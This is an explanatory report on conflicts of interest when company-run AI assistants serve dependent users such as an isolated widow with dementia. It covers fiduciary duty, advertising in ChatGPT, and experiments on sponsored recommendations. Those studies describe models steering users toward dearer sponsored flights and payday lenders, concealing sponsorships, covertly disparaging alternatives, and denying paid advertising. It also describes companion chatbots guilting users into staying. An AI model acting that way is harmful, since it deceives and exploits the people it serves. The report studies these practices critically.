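# Conflicts of interest when a company's AI assistant serves a dependent person

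## What is the conflict of interest, and who is a dependent user?

An AI assistant is a computer system that talks with a person over time and may act for them, for example by reordering groceries, booking a dentist or paying the gas bill. The American company OpenAI says in *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) that its assistant, ChatGPT, reaches 1.2 billion people a week. Since early 2025, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and several others have equipped their browsers and apps with assistants that act as well as talk, according to *Designing Loyalty* (2026), a Stanford University policy brief by Genasci Smith, Wu and King.

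Most people who use an AI assistant could manage without it, but some could not, or not easily. A person who lives alone, cannot read a website, or no longer remembers what washing powder cost last month may hand a large part of daily life to an assistant and have little way to check what it does. Some of the income of the provider, meaning the company or companies that control how the assistant behaves, may depend on what the user buys, how long the user stays or what the user reveals. The provider then has a reason to serve the user badly, and the user will probably not find out if it does.

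### Conflict, steering and the fiduciary's duties

A conflict of interest exists when someone who exercises judgment for another has an interest of their own that could bias that judgment, whether or not it does. A doctor who owns the laboratory that tests her patients' blood has a conflict even if she never orders a needless test. A provider steers a user when it moves them toward a choice because the provider profits from it, even though another choice would serve the user better. An outsider can often identify a conflict from a contract or a price list, but establishing steering requires comparing what the assistant recommended with what it would have recommended if nobody had paid.

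Lawyers have dealt with such conflicts for centuries through fiduciary duty. A fiduciary is a person or firm that the law binds to put another's interests first within a defined role. The standard example is a trustee, who manages property for a beneficiary. The duty of loyalty requires the fiduciary to act in the other party's interest and not to profit from conflicts without valid consent. The duty of care requires competence, so a trustee who invests the fund in a company without reading its accounts breaches it even without a selfish motive. The duty of candour requires the fiduciary to tell the other party the facts that matter to the relationship, including the fiduciary's own stake. Genasci Smith and colleagues draw on this duty when they ask providers to disclose referral fees and revenue-sharing deals that could influence an assistant's decisions.

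A trustee can breach the duty of loyalty even when the beneficiary can't show a loss. Suppose a trustee buys a house for a trust at $300,000. The house suits the beneficiary and an independent valuer would have named the same figure, but the seller secretly pays the trustee $5,000 for arranging the sale. The trustee has breached the duty, and a court can make him hand over the $5,000. The seller might have accepted $295,000 from an honest buyer, but the beneficiary does not have to prove that.

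An English court took this view as early as 1726. In *Keech v Sandford*, a trustee held a market lease for a child. When the landlord refused to renew it for the child, the trustee took the renewal for himself. The Lord Chancellor made him give it up, even though the child could not have had it. Genasci Smith and colleagues give the modern example of a lawyer who trades shares using what she learned while representing a client. She breaches her duty whether or not the client is harmed.

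The rule is this strict for practical reasons. A beneficiary seldom sees the choices that the trustee passed over, so a rule that required proof of loss would rarely catch anyone, and a trustee who knows he must surrender the profit has little reason to seek it. The drawback is that the rule also penalizes a trustee who found a good house and took a fee that changed nothing. However, a beneficiary who understands the arrangement may consent to it. An assistant's provider is not a trustee, and whether it should have a trustee's duties is disputed. But the house purchase shows that a trustee can do wrong without anyone losing money, so a provider that answers a question about conflicts with evidence about prices has addressed only whether anyone lost money.

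### Four kinds of dependence

A dependent user is someone who relies on the assistant for important parts of life and cannot easily check it, replace it or complain about it. Shoppers in an ordinary market protect themselves by comparing offers, noticing bad deals, switching sellers and complaining. People become dependent in different ways and lose different protections first.

Isolation mostly makes it harder for users to compare prices. People learn what things should cost from others, such as a neighbour who mentions a cheaper pharmacy or a daughter who notices a high price on a receipt. Someone who speaks to nobody all week has only the assistant's account of the market. Even a sociable user has some of this trouble because, as Genasci Smith and colleagues point out, the user of an AI agent may never see the options that the agent did not take.

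People with cognitive impairment may not notice signs of a conflict of interest. Trouble with bills and money is a common early sign of dementia, and it can appear while a person still converses well, so family and friends are slow to see it. A buyer who has forgotten last month's price cannot tell that this month's is higher. She may read the word "sponsored" above an offer and forget it before she chooses. Brain injury, intellectual disability and some medicines can produce similar problems.

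Practical reliance makes an assistant hard to leave but doesn't impair the user's judgment. For example, a blind man with a sharp mind may have taught an assistant about his pharmacy, bank and bus routes. He may notice an overcharge at once and stay anyway, because switching would mean weeks of setting up payment details, prescriptions and contacts with a tool he can't yet use. The assistant is useful because of what it has learned about him, which also makes it hard to replace.

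Emotional reliance is the form of dependence least like an ordinary consumer problem. A person who talks to an assistant every evening may come to think of it as a friend, and complaining or cancelling can then feel like accusing or losing that friend. Such a user may knowingly put up with the extra charge, and may become distressed if a relative suggests switching.

These conditions often occur together and make each other worse. An isolated person relies more on the assistant for company, and a person with dementia who lives alone has no one to notice problems for her. Dependence can also be temporary or vary from day to day. A man with both wrists in plaster depends on a voice assistant for six weeks. A bereaved woman may let it handle everything for some months, then go back to managing the bills herself. A person with early dementia has good days and bad ones. The term therefore describes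 a person's situation at a given time, and a protection that began only with a diagnosis would miss many of the people it was meant for. A user may also give the assistant broad permission to make purchases and payments while well, and that permission stays in force after the user can no longer supervise it.

Two features of assistants can leave a dependent person less protected than they would be in a shop. Careful customers in a shop protect careless ones by keeping down the shelf price, which everyone pays. An assistant makes recommendations to one person at a time, so a careful user's vigilance does not protect a confused user. The assistant may also be able to tell the two apart. Genasci Smith and colleagues warn that an agent with access to many parts of a person's life can infer cognitive decline or financial distress that the person never disclosed. A provider could use that inference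 to protect the user or to find the customers least likely to object.

### The widow: an invented example

In an invented case, an 82-year-old widow with early dementia lives alone and buys $9,000 of food, household goods and presents for her grandchildren each year through an AI assistant. For simplicity, we treat this as 90 purchases of $100 each. Each time, she could buy an ordinary item for $100 or a sponsored one, no better, for $108. When she buys the sponsored item, its seller pays the assistant's provider $5. The assistant's steering shifts 30% of her purchases, or 27 a year, from the ordinary item to the sponsored one.

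She loses 27 × $8, or $216, and the provider gains 27 × $5, or $135. The remaining $81 goes to the sellers, on top of whatever they earn from winning the sale. She loses $1.60 for every dollar the provider gains. If *s* is the share of purchases that steering shifts, she loses $720 × *s* a year and the provider gains $450 × *s*, so at a rate of 10% she would lose $72 and the provider would gain $45. The 30% rate is an assumption; rates measured in experiments vary widely.

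She loses $18 a month, or 2.4% of what she spends. She is unlikely to notice, and no lawyer would take the case. But 100,000 customers in her position would bring the provider $13.5 million a year. Genasci Smith and colleagues expect breaches of loyalty by AI agents to be similarly invisible to users and to cause each of them only minor damages.

The example also shows what dependence is worth to the provider. If the widow pays $8 a month for the assistant, the American price of the low-cost ChatGPT Go plan according to DeepLearning.AI's *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, she is worth $96 a year without steering and $231 with it. If *p* is the chance that she finds out about the steering and leaves, the provider earns more on average by steering when (1 − *p*) × 231 is more than 96, or when *p* is below about 58%. That chance might well be near 58% for a shopper who checks prices, but it may be close to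 zero for a woman who does not remember the old price and has nobody to ask.

The sum leaves out lawsuits, bad publicity and the other customers who might leave if a newspaper reported her story. A company that relies on customers' trust has reason to fear these costs. Whether they are large enough to deter it depends on someone discovering the steering, and dependent users are badly placed to do that.

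### How the provider earns, and where the money can enter

In the example, a seller pays the provider a fee on each sale. A provider can also profit from a user in other ways, and each can affect the user through different parts of the product.

The deepest part is the training objective, the measure of success that a developer uses when adjusting a model's behaviour. A preference learned in training is spread through the model's internal numbers, so there is no single line to read and delete. The system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the provider gives the model before the conversation begins, is easier to inspect, though it is normally hidden from the user. During retrieval and ranking, software fetches products or web pages and puts them in order before the model writes its answer. The provider also chooses the tools, which are the shops, booking sites and payment services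 that the assistant can reach, and sets the defaults, which decide what happens when the user says nothing. It may also run a separate advertising system that places paid messages near the answer without changing it.

| Revenue route | What brings in the money | Where it can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | Sellers pay for views, clicks or sales | A separate advertising system; also ranking or the system prompt, and the training objective if the developer rewards ad revenue |
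| Commissions | A fee or percentage on each purchase | Ranking of offers; choice of the shops and booking sites that the assistant can use |
| Self-preferencing | Profit on the provider's own goods and services | Defaults, choice of tools, ranking |
| Subscription retention | A monthly fee for as long as the user stays | The training objective, if it rewards long or frequent conversations; instructions on how to handle a cancellation; automatic renewal |
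| Paid upgrades | A higher fee for a dearer plan | Instructions to suggest the upgrade; defaults that make the cheap plan run short |
| Use of data | Better ad targeting, knowledge of rivals' sales, material for training | Default settings for memory and sharing; tools that ask for more access than the task needs |

Much of the public argument concerns advertising and the training objective. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, asks how users can trust a model to put accuracy before profit if a company trains or fine-tunes it to generate advertising revenue. The question is hypothetical and isn't evidence that OpenAI trains ChatGPT this way. Andrew Frank, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told Digiday that the difficulty lies in "what advertising looks like in an advice system", where the same product has to keep the user's trust while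 also serving the advertiser.

Commissions come closest to the widow's case, but OpenAI's history with them is short. *ChatGPT Shows Ads* records that in September 2025 the company began letting users buy from Etsy, Walmart and other merchants inside ChatGPT. *How ChatGPT Ads Work*, a guide by the marketing agency Top Growth Marketing, reports that OpenAI has since shut down the checkout and now charges retailers for placement. If that is right, OpenAI's current conflict of interest is over which retailers it shows users, and commissions on completed sales are a concern only with other providers.

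Subscriptions, often proposed as the clean alternative, remove the seller's money but leave the provider with an interest in keeping the user. That may be the more serious conflict for someone who relies on the assistant for company, because encouraging her to join a lunch club would do her good but might also lead her to cancel sooner. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* states that ads go only to users on the Free and Go plans, and not to those on Plus, Pro or Enterprise. Users can therefore pay to be rid of the advertising conflict, which gives them one more reason to upgrade, but a widow on a small pension is among the people least able to afford it.

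The closest parallel to the trustee's case is the provider's use of data. Suppose the widow's assistant buys the right item at the right price from an independent shop, and the provider keeps a record of the sale to learn what its rival charges. She has lost nothing, but Genasci Smith and colleagues would still count this as a breach by a shopping agent's operator unless she had given informed consent. The same principle applies to the share-trading lawyer.

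Outside companies can also pay to influence an assistant's answers without paying its provider. *The AI platform updates agencies need on their radar*, an IPA briefing for British advertising agencies, describes how the magazine *TIME* has been making articles for AI programs to read, including brand-sponsored information. The "sponsored" label can disappear when an assistant uses the content in a recommendation. Perplexity, an AI search company, has reportedly blocked the material. Because the provider earns nothing from the sponsorship, this is not steering as defined above, but a user who follows the recommendation may be just as badly off.

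### How ChatGPT chooses an advertisement

OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026, and its system is the largest working example of the separate kind. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) sets out the design. While one system writes the reply, another looks for an ad, in roughly this order:

1. Software turns the context of the conversation into search queries and into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent its meaning.
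2. It compares these with an index of available ads and pulls out the near matches.
3. A language model trained for the purpose interprets the chat and nominates candidates.
4. Further checks test each candidate for eligibility, relevance and likely engagement. Filters apply the advertiser's targeting and OpenAI's policies, keep campaigns within budget, and remove duplicates.
5. An auction tool, and not the language model, settles which ad appears and what the advertiser pays.
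6. A last check can suppress an ad that is inappropriate or arrives too late.
7. ChatGPT shows the ad below its reply, under a neutral introduction that a different model has written.

When OpenAI launched ads, it said that it matches them to the topic of the conversation, past chats and past interactions with ads (quoted in Battelle, *First Look at OpenAI Ads*, 2026). Whether it uses anything beyond the current conversation depends on the country and the user's settings (OpenAI, *A milestone in expanding access to AI*, 2026). Advertisers do not see the chats but receive totals, such as how many people clicked.

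OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT* calls the auction in step 5 a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction". In the textbook version, each ad's score is its bid multiplied by its relevance. The highest score wins, and the winner pays just enough to have beaten the runner-up. Suppose one seller bids $5 a click with a relevance of 0.4 and another bids $3 with a relevance of 0.8. The scores are 2.0 and 2.4, so the $3 bidder wins and pays 2.0 ÷ 0.8, or $2.50. (For campaigns that pay by the click, the help page recommends starting with a maximum bid of $3 to $5.) The weighting helps the user somewhat, because it keeps a rich advertiser from buying its way into conversations where its product is irrelevant. But relevance doesn't measure value for money. Two brands of the same washing powder are equally relevant to a woman who needs washing powder, so the higher bidder wins even if its brand costs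 her more. The textbook formula doesn't account for an unsponsored packet at $100 that would have done as well as the sponsored one at $108.

Advertisers' payments to OpenAI are now tied more closely to what users decide to do. OpenAI introduced per-click bidding in May 2026, in *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads*. By the end of August, according to OpenAI, these campaigns and those optimized for outcomes such as purchases together made up the majority. A provider paid for clicks rather than views has an interest in persuading users as well as getting their attention. OpenAI has also taken on some of the persuading. Engage's *ChatGPT Ads, l'AI modifica automaticamente le creatività pubblicitarie in base alle conversazioni* (2026) reported that from 29 October 2026 OpenAI's software may, by default, change an ad's title, text, images, language and destination link in real time to suit the conversation.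 MediaPost's *OpenAI Unveils New, Autonomous Ad Enhancements* (2026) noted that not all advertisers are comfortable with that much automated control.

OpenAI's advertising services, models and code are separate from those that write replies, so an ad auction has no direct way to change a reply, and OpenAI states that advertising does not influence its answers. If that holds, the widow who asks for a kettle gets an honest answer with an ad underneath, and she loses her $8 only if she taps the ad. That risk is much smaller than the risk from an answer that advertisers had paid to change, but avoiding it depends on her ability to tell the answer from the ad, which her illness impairs. The separation also doesn't cover how OpenAI trains and tests the model that writes the replies. A company could keep the two systems completely separate and still come to favour, in training, a model whose conversations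 turn to shopping more often. These accounts give no sign that OpenAI does this, but the architecture alone could not rule it out.

OpenAI's advertising business has grown fast. Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026) gave the company's goals as $2.5 billion of ad revenue in 2026 and $100 billion by 2030. At the end of August OpenAI reported an annualised rate of $1 billion, with tens of thousands of advertisers, and by October the program covered 89 countries. In early December its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, put the rate at $3 billion after the Cyber Monday sales of 30 November, up from $2 billion before the holiday season, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). An annualised rate scales revenue from a recent period up to a full year, so a shopping holiday inflates it. OpenAI expects about $35 billion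 of revenue from all sources in 2026, so advertising is still a small part of the company, though meeting the 2030 goal would make it a very large one. OpenAI has also signed deals with two advertising-technology firms to sell ChatGPT ad space that would otherwise go unused, according to The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space*.

### Sponsored Agents and Alexa for Shopping

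In September 2026 OpenAI announced a test of a different ad format in *Reimagining advertising with AI*. A user who clicks on certain ads enters a conversation with a Sponsored Agent, an assistant that speaks for the advertiser. According to the trade newsletter Shopifreaks, in *OpenAI tests a ChatGPT ad format where the click opens a conversation* (2026), the advertiser shapes this agent with its own instructions, product lists, live data connections and forms for collecting customers' details. The entry point here is the system prompt, which the seller writes. The Korean journalist 최 (2026) reported in *챗GPT 광고, 배너 넘어 '대화형'으로⋯오픈AI, 후원 에이전트 시험* that OpenAI clearly labels these conversations as advertising and keeps them separate from ChatGPT's own answers and the user's earlier chats. 최 also reported that the test involves some American advertisers.

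A Sponsored Agent has no hidden conflict of interest, because its purpose is openly to sell. The danger for a dependent user is confusion. A sponsored conversation is harder to keep recognizing as advertising than a printed ad, because it goes on for many turns in the app where she usually gets advice, and she has to remember throughout that the agent now represents the seller. A person with early dementia may not manage that, and an isolated person may simply be glad of the conversation.

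Amazon, by contrast, runs the shop, the advertising business and the assistant. In April 2025 it introduced Buy for Me, an agent that buys goods Amazon does not stock from other companies' websites while the shopper stays in Amazon's app. In May 2026 it made the agent part of Alexa for Shopping, which uses a user's full shopping history, preferences and audio data to recommend products and buy them. Genasci Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the agent gives shoppers more choice and saves them effort, but they also find that nearly every commercial motive applies to it. Amazon gains from keeping the shopper in its app, from the data on each transaction, including those with its competitors, and potentially from recommendations that favour its advertising partners. Amazon does not tell users how the agent weighs Amazon's products against alternatives, or whether profit margins and advertising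 relationships influence the comparison.

They describe an incentive but don't measure whether Alexa for Shopping acts on it. Still, the difference from ChatGPT's arrangement matters for someone like the widow. A ChatGPT ad sits below the answer, where she or her daughter could in principle see it and ignore it. If she asks a shopping agent to order washing powder, the agent chooses among sellers before she hears a brand name, and a payment that affected the ranking might not show in the reply.

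## Do assistants steer users toward what pays the provider?

*Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (2026) cites a July 2026 survey of 2,338 American adults. Of those who used AI at least occasionally, 57.5% recalled buying something on a chatbot's recommendation, and the same share recalled deciding against a purchase because of what a chatbot told them. These are memories of purchases at any time, so they can't establish that a chatbot caused a sale or that a seller had paid for the recommendation.

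Most of the evidence on paid recommendations comes from experiments in which researchers wrote the provider's instructions. These experiments show how models respond to those instructions. There is much less evidence on whether any large provider has given its models such instructions.

### A suggestion in the system prompt

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models from seven families, including GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, as a travel company's booking assistant. Some airlines paid the company an extra commission, and the system prompt suggested, but did not require, that the model prioritize them. The researchers picked the sponsors at random for each trial so that a model's bias toward a particular brand would not distort the result. They ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting (answering at once or reasoning first) and type of user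 (well-off or disadvantaged, as indicated by details such as occupation).

The researchers used the philosopher Paul Grice's rules for cooperative conversation and American advertising policy to identify seven kinds of conflict. They tested five with flight booking and the other two with a study assistant and a request for financial advice.

| Situation | What counted against the user | Result |
|---|---|---|
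| Two similar flights, the sponsored one nearly twice the price | Recommending the dearer flight | 18 of 23 models did so more than half the time |
| The user asks to book an airline that is not a sponsor | Bringing up a sponsor's flight | Every model did so at times, Grok 4.1 Fast in every trial |
| The model describes both flights | Describing the sponsored one more favourably | From almost never (Claude 4.5 Opus) to about 95% (Grok 4.1 Fast) |
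| The user might distrust a sponsored suggestion | Leaving out the sponsorship | 65% on average |
| The sponsored flight has a drawback, its price | Leaving out the price | 21% on average, mostly in weaker models |
| The user wants help with a maths problem that the model can solve | Also promoting a sponsored study service | From 0% (GPT-5.1) to 47% (Grok 4.1 Fast) |
| A user in serious financial trouble asks for advice, and payday lenders are sponsors | Suggesting the lenders | At least 60% in nine of ten models, 0–1% in Claude 4.5 Opus |

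Grok 4.1 Fast chose the more expensive flight 83% of the time, compared with 50% for GPT-5.1 and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. Because the prompt only made a suggestion, models could choose the cheaper flight without disobeying it. Two rewordings of the suggestion made no significant difference.

A booking assistant that favours its employer's partners is arguably behaving like any shop assistant, which is a fair defence of the results in the first row of the table but a weaker defence of those in the fourth. Customers in a shop know who employs the assistant, but in about two thirds of the cases where a model brought up a sponsor's flight, it did not tell the user about the sponsorship. Even Claude 4.5 Opus, which almost never promoted the payday lenders, left the sponsorship out at least 95% of the time. In fiduciary terms, this is a failure of candour, and it deprives the user of the fact that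 would lead a careful person to check.

The researchers detected no false statements about fares, flight times or stopovers. The models steered users by selecting, emphasizing and omitting information, so a daughter who checked her mother's conversations for lies would have found none.

### How firm the numbers are

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated four of these tests on ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and on two models from the original set, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The sponsored flight cost $1,200 to $1,500 and the other $500 to $700. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time on average, ranging from 17% to 81%, and the two OpenAI models recommended it 53% of the time. The basic finding therefore holds on a mostly different group of models.

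The exact rates are less certain. Both studies used another language model to classify the replies. When Maier and colleagues gave the same 1,000 replies to three different judging models, the rate of sponsored recommendations was 47%, 65% or 71%, depending on the model. Their first attempt had produced 4.7%, because the judging model reached its output limit while reasoning and returned no verdict. A comparison between two groups of users is more reliable than any single percentage if the same model judges both.

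The payday loan results need a closer look because they come nearest to serious harm. Maier and colleagues report that the two OpenAI models promoted a lender in 200 of 200 trials, and the open-weight models in 958 of 1,000. They counted a reply as promotion if it contained a lender's name or a phrase such as "payday loan", even if it warned the user against such loans. They checked 30 replies by hand and put the overcount below 2%, but even if all 30 had been classified correctly, the error rate could still be nearly 10%. The true figure is probably still high, given what Wu and colleagues found, but it is less certain than "200 of 200" suggests.

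Neither study covers models released after May 2026, so the assistants that people use at the end of the year have not been tested for this. Newer models will not necessarily do better. Wu and colleagues found that larger models treated users much better in the Claude and Gemini families, slightly better in the GPT family, and worse in the Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama families.

### Richer users and poorer ones

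In the flight test, the models generally recommended the more expensive sponsored flight more often to well-off users (64% of the time) than to disadvantaged users (49%). One might expect a commercially biased assistant to do the opposite. Working through the problem before answering widened the gap, raising the rate for well-off users by about 17 percentage points and lowering it for disadvantaged users by about 9, though the second change is within the margin of error. Maier and colleagues found a gap in the same direction in all ten open-weight models.

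Wu and colleagues used a simple formula to separate the user's interest from the company's. The probability that a model recommends the sponsored flight is

*P* = σ( α + β × (*c*ₙ − *c*ₛ) / *w* + γ × *r* × *c*ₛ )

Here *c*ₙ is the price of the ordinary flight, *c*ₛ is the price of the sponsored one, *w* is the user's wealth and *r* is the commission rate. The function σ turns any number into a probability. The intercept α is the model's baseline tendency to recommend the sponsor, while β and γ measure its sensitivity to the user's loss and the company's gain, respectively. The user's loss is the extra cost as a share of wealth. If the flights cost $600 and $1,350, the extra $750 is 150% of the wealth of someone with $500, but less than 0.4% of the wealth of someone with $200,000.

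Maier and colleagues ran this test on GPT-3.5 Turbo with 1,200 trials. At a 1% commission, the model recommended the sponsored flight to 15% of users with $500 and 93% of users with $200,000. Raising the commission to 20% changed the rate by at most 7 percentage points at any level of wealth. The researchers also consider their intercept of 0.81 a close match for the original 0.86, but the two may not be comparable. Maier and colleagues treat the intercepts published by Wu and colleagues as log-odds, but those intercepts all lie between 0 and 1 and look like probabilities. The effect of wealth does not depend on this comparison.

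The amount of money the company made thus had almost no effect on GPT-3.5 Turbo's behavior. The model followed the suggestion in its instructions but held back when the user plainly couldn't afford the result. The newer models also adjusted more consistently to the user's wealth than to the commission. In these tests, the provider's financial interest affected the user through instructions written on the provider's behalf.

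The finding is less reassuring for dependent users, because they aren't necessarily poor. These models would treat a widow with dementia, a paid-off house and $200,000 in savings as a customer who can afford the higher fare, although she is less able than most poor people to notice it. Restraint based on affordability would also do little to protect users from steering on small purchases. In the invented widow's case, the extra $8 on each sponsored item is 0.16% of the wealth of someone with only $5,000. The extra $750 on the flight would be an equally small share for someone with about $470,000. If models behave as the formula supposes, they would steer a fairly poor person's weekly grocery orders about as readily as a rich person's flights.

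The models didn't always show this restraint, either. When the user could afford only the cheaper ticket, they still recommended the more expensive one 21% of the time on average. When a user had asked for a particular airline, Llama 4 Maverick with reasoning mentioned the sponsor's flight more often to disadvantaged users (53%) than to well-off ones (31%), and Qwen 3 Next showed a similar pattern.

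None of the user profiles described confusion, isolation or disability. These experiments therefore don't show whether a model that recognized signs of memory loss would become more careful, as most models did when the user was poor, or would treat the user as an easier sale.

### Telling the model whom to put first

If the provider's instructions cause the steering, better instructions might prevent it. Wu and colleagues tried prompts that told models to serve only the customer's interests, serve only the company's, or weigh both equally. Most models shifted in the intended direction, but many still fell far short of putting the customer first. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended the sponsored flight more often under nearly every version, often above 90% even when told to serve only the customer. Claude 4.5 Opus, with extended reasoning off, recommended it much less often under every version.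 In a study by Maier and colleagues, the customer-only instruction lowered GPT-4o's rate from 45% to 26%.

A provider that writes "put the customer first" into its system prompt has not shown that its assistant does so. To show that, it would have to measure how the model it uses behaves, and measure again when it changes models.

Instructions from the user worked better. Maier and colleagues added a sentence to the user's message asking the assistant to list all the flights in a neutral table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one. Sponsored recommendations fell from 47% to 1% in the open-weight models and from 53% to zero in the two OpenAI models. Asking for the cheapest flight with a suitable schedule, without a table, lowered the open-weight rate to 2.4%. Asking the assistant to act as an independent travel adviser lowered it only to 20%.

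Maier and colleagues conclude that teaching people to use AI well is the strongest remedy they measured. That may be right for a confident traveller. But the prompt that worked asks for a table and also tells the model to choose on price, which is a large part of what the user wanted the assistant to work out. It can only help if the cheaper flight has reached the model. If a shopping assistant's search software had already dropped the unsponsored washing powder, the table would contain only sponsored products. A person with early dementia would also have to remember the prompt, use it every time and read the table. Maier and colleagues accept that neither education nor price-comparison sites would protect the payday-loan user, who is in no position to shop around.

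### Do people follow the advice, and do they notice?

A biased recommendation does harm only if people act on it. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro tested whether they do in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), a study of 2,012 American e-book readers. Each person chose a book to keep from a catalogue of about 5,500, using either an ordinary search page or a chatbot. The chatbots ran on five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so people who ignored the promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

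| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Correctly identified promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

(The last column gives an accuracy score, in which people who noticed no bias count as zero.)

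The chat format alone made little difference. Instructing the models to persuade did change people's choices, and advertising labels did not significantly reduce that effect. All the models praised the sponsored books, but they persuaded people more by disparaging the others. Conversations were most likely to end in a sponsored choice when the model attached caveats to unsponsored books or described them flatly. The models rarely made things up. Readers can see from an advertising label which book is sponsored, but not that the model has also undersold the alternatives.

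This experiment measures persuasion more than harm. Because the researchers assigned sponsorship at random, the sponsored books were on average no worse than the rest. When offered a dollar in place of their book, participants exposed to the persuasion kept the book about as often as the others did. After the researchers explained the promotion, only about 5 in 100 changed their minds. Nobody paid a higher price either, so the experiment does not establish steering in the strict sense.

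Still, the results help to judge the 30% rate assumed in the widow's case. Compared with the search page, the openly persuasive chatbot raised sponsored choices by 39 percentage points and the covert one by 18. At 18 points, the widow would lose about $132 a year and the provider would gain about $82. The comparison is rough because books, unlike washing powder, are a matter of taste, but it suggests that 30% is plausible for an assistant instructed to sell.

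For an earlier paper, *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that inferred a user's interests from the conversation, picked a matching product from a list and advertised it within the reply. If a user asked for a diet and exercise routine, for example, the plan might mention a particular fitness app. The 179 participants, who believed they were assessing the chatbot's personality, used it for about half an hour on tasks such as planning meals or drafting a cover letter. Some saw no ads, some saw unlabelled ads, and some saw ads with a small "Sponsored" link under the reply.

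Between two thirds and seven eighths of the people who received ads noticed products or brands in the replies, but fewer recognized them as advertising. One said that the chatbot seemed to be just making suggestions. About half of those shown the label did not notice it. *Ads That Talk Back*, a later presentation of the study by Tang, Sun and colleagues, reports that 51.7% did. Only a handful clicked on the label. More people tried to deal with the ads by talking to the chatbot, for instance asking it to remove the part about Nike. One participant asked it whether anyone was paying it to advertise, and it answered no.

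Participants rated replies with unlabelled ads as more helpful and credible than replies with no ads, at least when the chatbot ran on GPT-4o. That result deserves little weight because each group had only about 30 people. Participants' failure to recognize the ads is more convincing, because it fits what Salvi and colleagues later found in a much larger sample. Tang and colleagues also set their system to advertise at every relevant opportunity, and it did so nearly eight times per conversation on average. They note that rarer ads might annoy people less and be even harder to spot.

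### What ChatGPT shows, and to whom

The people in these experiments used chatbots that the researchers had built. Evidence about a product on the market comes mainly from an audit of ChatGPT published in August 2026. In *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (2026), published by Brookings, an American research institute, Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa describe their audit as a large-scale analysis of who sees ads on the free and low-cost plans. Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them* reports that the team, which also included Ro Encarnación, created 91 simulated accounts to represent people from neighbourhoods with different incomes and racial make-up. The team collected 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers over more than 127,000 conversations.

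Accounts with lower incomes were more likely to receive ads. The odds of seeing an ad fell by about 2% for every additional $1,000 of median household income. At that rate, an account with an income $50,000 higher than another's would have a little over a third of its odds, though this is approximate because the published figure is rounded. The team found no significant link with race but cautioned that the sample was too small to be conclusive. They also could not tell why income mattered. Advertisers might target certain audiences, or the simulated users might have had different kinds of conversation.

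Wu and colleagues found that models steered richer users more, while this audit found that poorer users were shown more ads. Both can be true, because Wu and colleagues tested what a model recommends under a researcher's instructions, and the audit measured how often a separate advertising system puts an ad below the reply. The income gap in ads may be wider than the audit found, since people with more money can move to a plan without ads.

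The audit recorded roughly one ad per 35 conversations, but the search-marketing company SE Ranking found ads on 25% to 30% of commercial queries in a test of 50,000 prompts (reported in Kitson, 2026, *ChatGPT shows adverts for a quarter of commercial search queries*). Someone who uses ChatGPT mainly to shop would see many more ads than someone who uses it to write letters.

The auditors found the ads clearly separated from ChatGPT's replies, which is consistent with OpenAI's description of how it selects ads. This finding concerns page layout and doesn't show whether the replies favour companies that advertise. Testing that would require comparing answers about advertisers with answers about similar firms that don't advertise, and this work includes no such test of ChatGPT.

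OpenAI keeps ads away from some users and subjects. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, it states that it shows no ads to users who say they are under 18 or whom it predicts to be under 18. According to its help page, it also shows no ads near personal health, mental health and politics. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*, counted four changes to the rules between March and August 2026. Some health and financial companies may now advertise if they meet OpenAI's criteria, though still not beside conversations about a user's own health. These protections depend on the user's age and the subject of the conversation, so they don't cover a woman with dementia who asks about kettles.

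Some advertising reaches the assistant before it reaches the user. *Ads for Agents* (2026) measures servers that deliver ads through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to outside tools. Such an ad becomes part of the material the model uses to write its reply, so the user sees the ad's label only if the model includes it. Users can't count on seeing the label, because models in Wu and colleagues' study often left out sponsorships.

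### Steering toward more use

A provider can also profit by keeping a person in conversation. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) traces one source of this conflict to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's reactions to a model's answers to train it. If those reactions track what keeps users engaged rather than what benefits them, the developer has an interest that can diverge from theirs, whether it earns money from ads, subscriptions or anything else. Correcting one bad habit in the model may improve its answers without removing the conflict, because the developer still has the same interest when it makes its next decision.

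The most direct evidence comes from companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or partner. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Uğuralp, in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), examined 1,200 goodbyes across six of the most downloaded apps. In about four cases out of ten, the chatbot responded with an emotional appeal to stay, such as making the user feel guilty for leaving, hinting at something they would miss, or carrying on as though they had not said goodbye. In role-play, some chatbots described holding the user back by the arm. One of the six, a wellness app called Flourish, produced no such appeals, so they are avoidable.

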